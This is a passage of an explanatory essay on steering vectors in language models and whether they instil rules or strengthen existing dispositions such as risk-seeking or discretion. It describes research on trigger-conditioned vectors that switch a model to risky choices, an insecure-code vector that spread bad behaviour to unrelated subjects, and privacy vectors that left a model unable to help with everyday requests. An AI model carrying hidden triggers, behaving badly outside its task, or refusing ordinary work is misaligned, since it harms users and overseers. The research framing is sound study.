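Wang and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call a fuzzy hypothesis. The model already represents the relevant concept, such as risk, and many of its internal processes use that representation. Training finds a vector that activates the representation, so the model chooses risky options, describes itself as risk-seeking and gives itself a high rating for risk appetite without having learned these as separate skills.

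Some evidence directly supports the hypothesis. Multiplying a vector by the table the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores shows which tokens the vector favours. For a vector extracted from a model trained to choose safe options, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". But the vectors for cities and functions didn't favour any recognisable words. The learned vectors were also very different from the obvious candidate, the activation for the real name minus the activation for the code name. Training again from a different random start gave a vector pointing in another direction. Different vectors can have the same effect, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but nobody can confirm it by inspecting the vector.

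If the hypothesis is right, a vector should generalise to all the cases its concept covers and no others. Bozoukov and colleagues found this pattern, and found no general vector for a model's knowledge of its own habits. Their vectors for risky choices and insecure code had cosine similarities near zero. When they steered a model with one vector and asked about the other habit, the model described that habit correctly only 10 to 22 per cent of the time.

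A concept vector could also produce the right answers to the questions in these tests quite easily. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a model with the concept of risk strongly activated may well answer "risk" even if it has no information about its own choices. Other questions required a rating from 0 to 100, which takes a little more than making one word more likely. The function task is harder to explain this way, because a correct description of 3x + 2 has to get both numbers right.

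A vector can also bring out an ability the model already has by changing how its reply starts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improved a model's reasoning and recovered much of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector at the last layer worked mainly on the first token of the reply, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. This was enough to start the step-by-step reasoning that the model could already do.

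### Conditional behaviour from a constant vector

Only a fourth task in the out-of-context work required a vector to produce different behavior in different circumstances, so it comes closest to a rule with a condition. Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose risky options when its prompt contained a certain trigger and safe options otherwise. They added the same vector at the last token before every answer, whether or not the trigger was there. On new examples of the same kind, the steered model was right almost every time.

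The researchers propose a mechanism based on attention. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to ten earlier tokens, including the trigger, so each gets 10 per cent. The vector changes the last token's query, which helps determine how much it attends to each earlier token. If this raises the trigger's score from 0 to 4 while the others stay at 0, the trigger's share rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86 per cent. The last token then receives mostly the trigger's information, which happens to push towards risk. If the prompt has no trigger, no token stands out and the vector changes little. The vector therefore only makes the model attend to a condition that is already in the prompt. When the researchers restored the last token's unsteered query at every layer, the trigger stopped working, which supports this explanation, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

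A privacy vector could work in the same way, by making the model check for a record of consent before it answers. This is more promising than the earlier argument against fixed vectors would suggest. But the steered model failed the out-of-context part of this task, doing worse than the original model when asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. Fine-tuning failed too, so this isn't evidence against vectors in particular, but it does mean that the vector produced the conditional behaviour only in the format it was trained on.

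### A rule or a familiar disposition

A disposition is a general tendency the model already has, such as caution, which a vector can strengthen or weaken. Applying a rule means acting differently when the rule's condition changes, even if the topic and tone stay the same. In the experiments that showed broad transfer, steering seems to have strengthened a disposition. The model became more inclined to take risks, mention hints or break moral rules, and where the figures allow a check, it did so about equally whether or not the condition held. Only one vector's effect depended on the condition, and that dependence didn't carry over to a new form of question.

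The difference matters because a disposition can extend well past the rule. The insecure-code vector made by Cao and colleagues, for example, caused bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Training on withheld diagnoses could likewise activate a general idea of discretion, which would cover fertility treatment and prescriptions without further examples, and would also keep Anna's results from her brother. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had nearly the same effect on a model's reasoning, which illustrates how broad the activated concept can be.

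Still, selecting something familiar might be enough for this rule. Medical confidentiality is a common norm, and models are trained on many descriptions of it, including the part about consent. If a model already represents "share a patient's information only with permission" as one concept, and connects it to the facts of each conversation, a vector that activates that concept could get the exceptions right without being trained on all of them. There is no sign that the existing privacy vectors activate such a concept, since they reduced leaks on new benchmarks but left the model unable to help with everyday requests. But they came from averages and directions of variation, and a vector trained on correct replies both with and without consent might do better.

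Testing an invented rule would show whether the method works more generally. A clinic could train one vector on the medical rule and another on a rule no model has read about, such as "Do not reveal a person's appointment times unless that person's file has a green label." Both rules require the model to match a condition to the right person, but only the medical rule is based on a familiar concept. Suppose the first vector handled new wording, new records, withdrawn permission and email drafting, while the second worked only on conversations like its training examples. Then the first vector was selecting a norm the model already had, and the clinic could not assume that vectors for its other rules would work as well.
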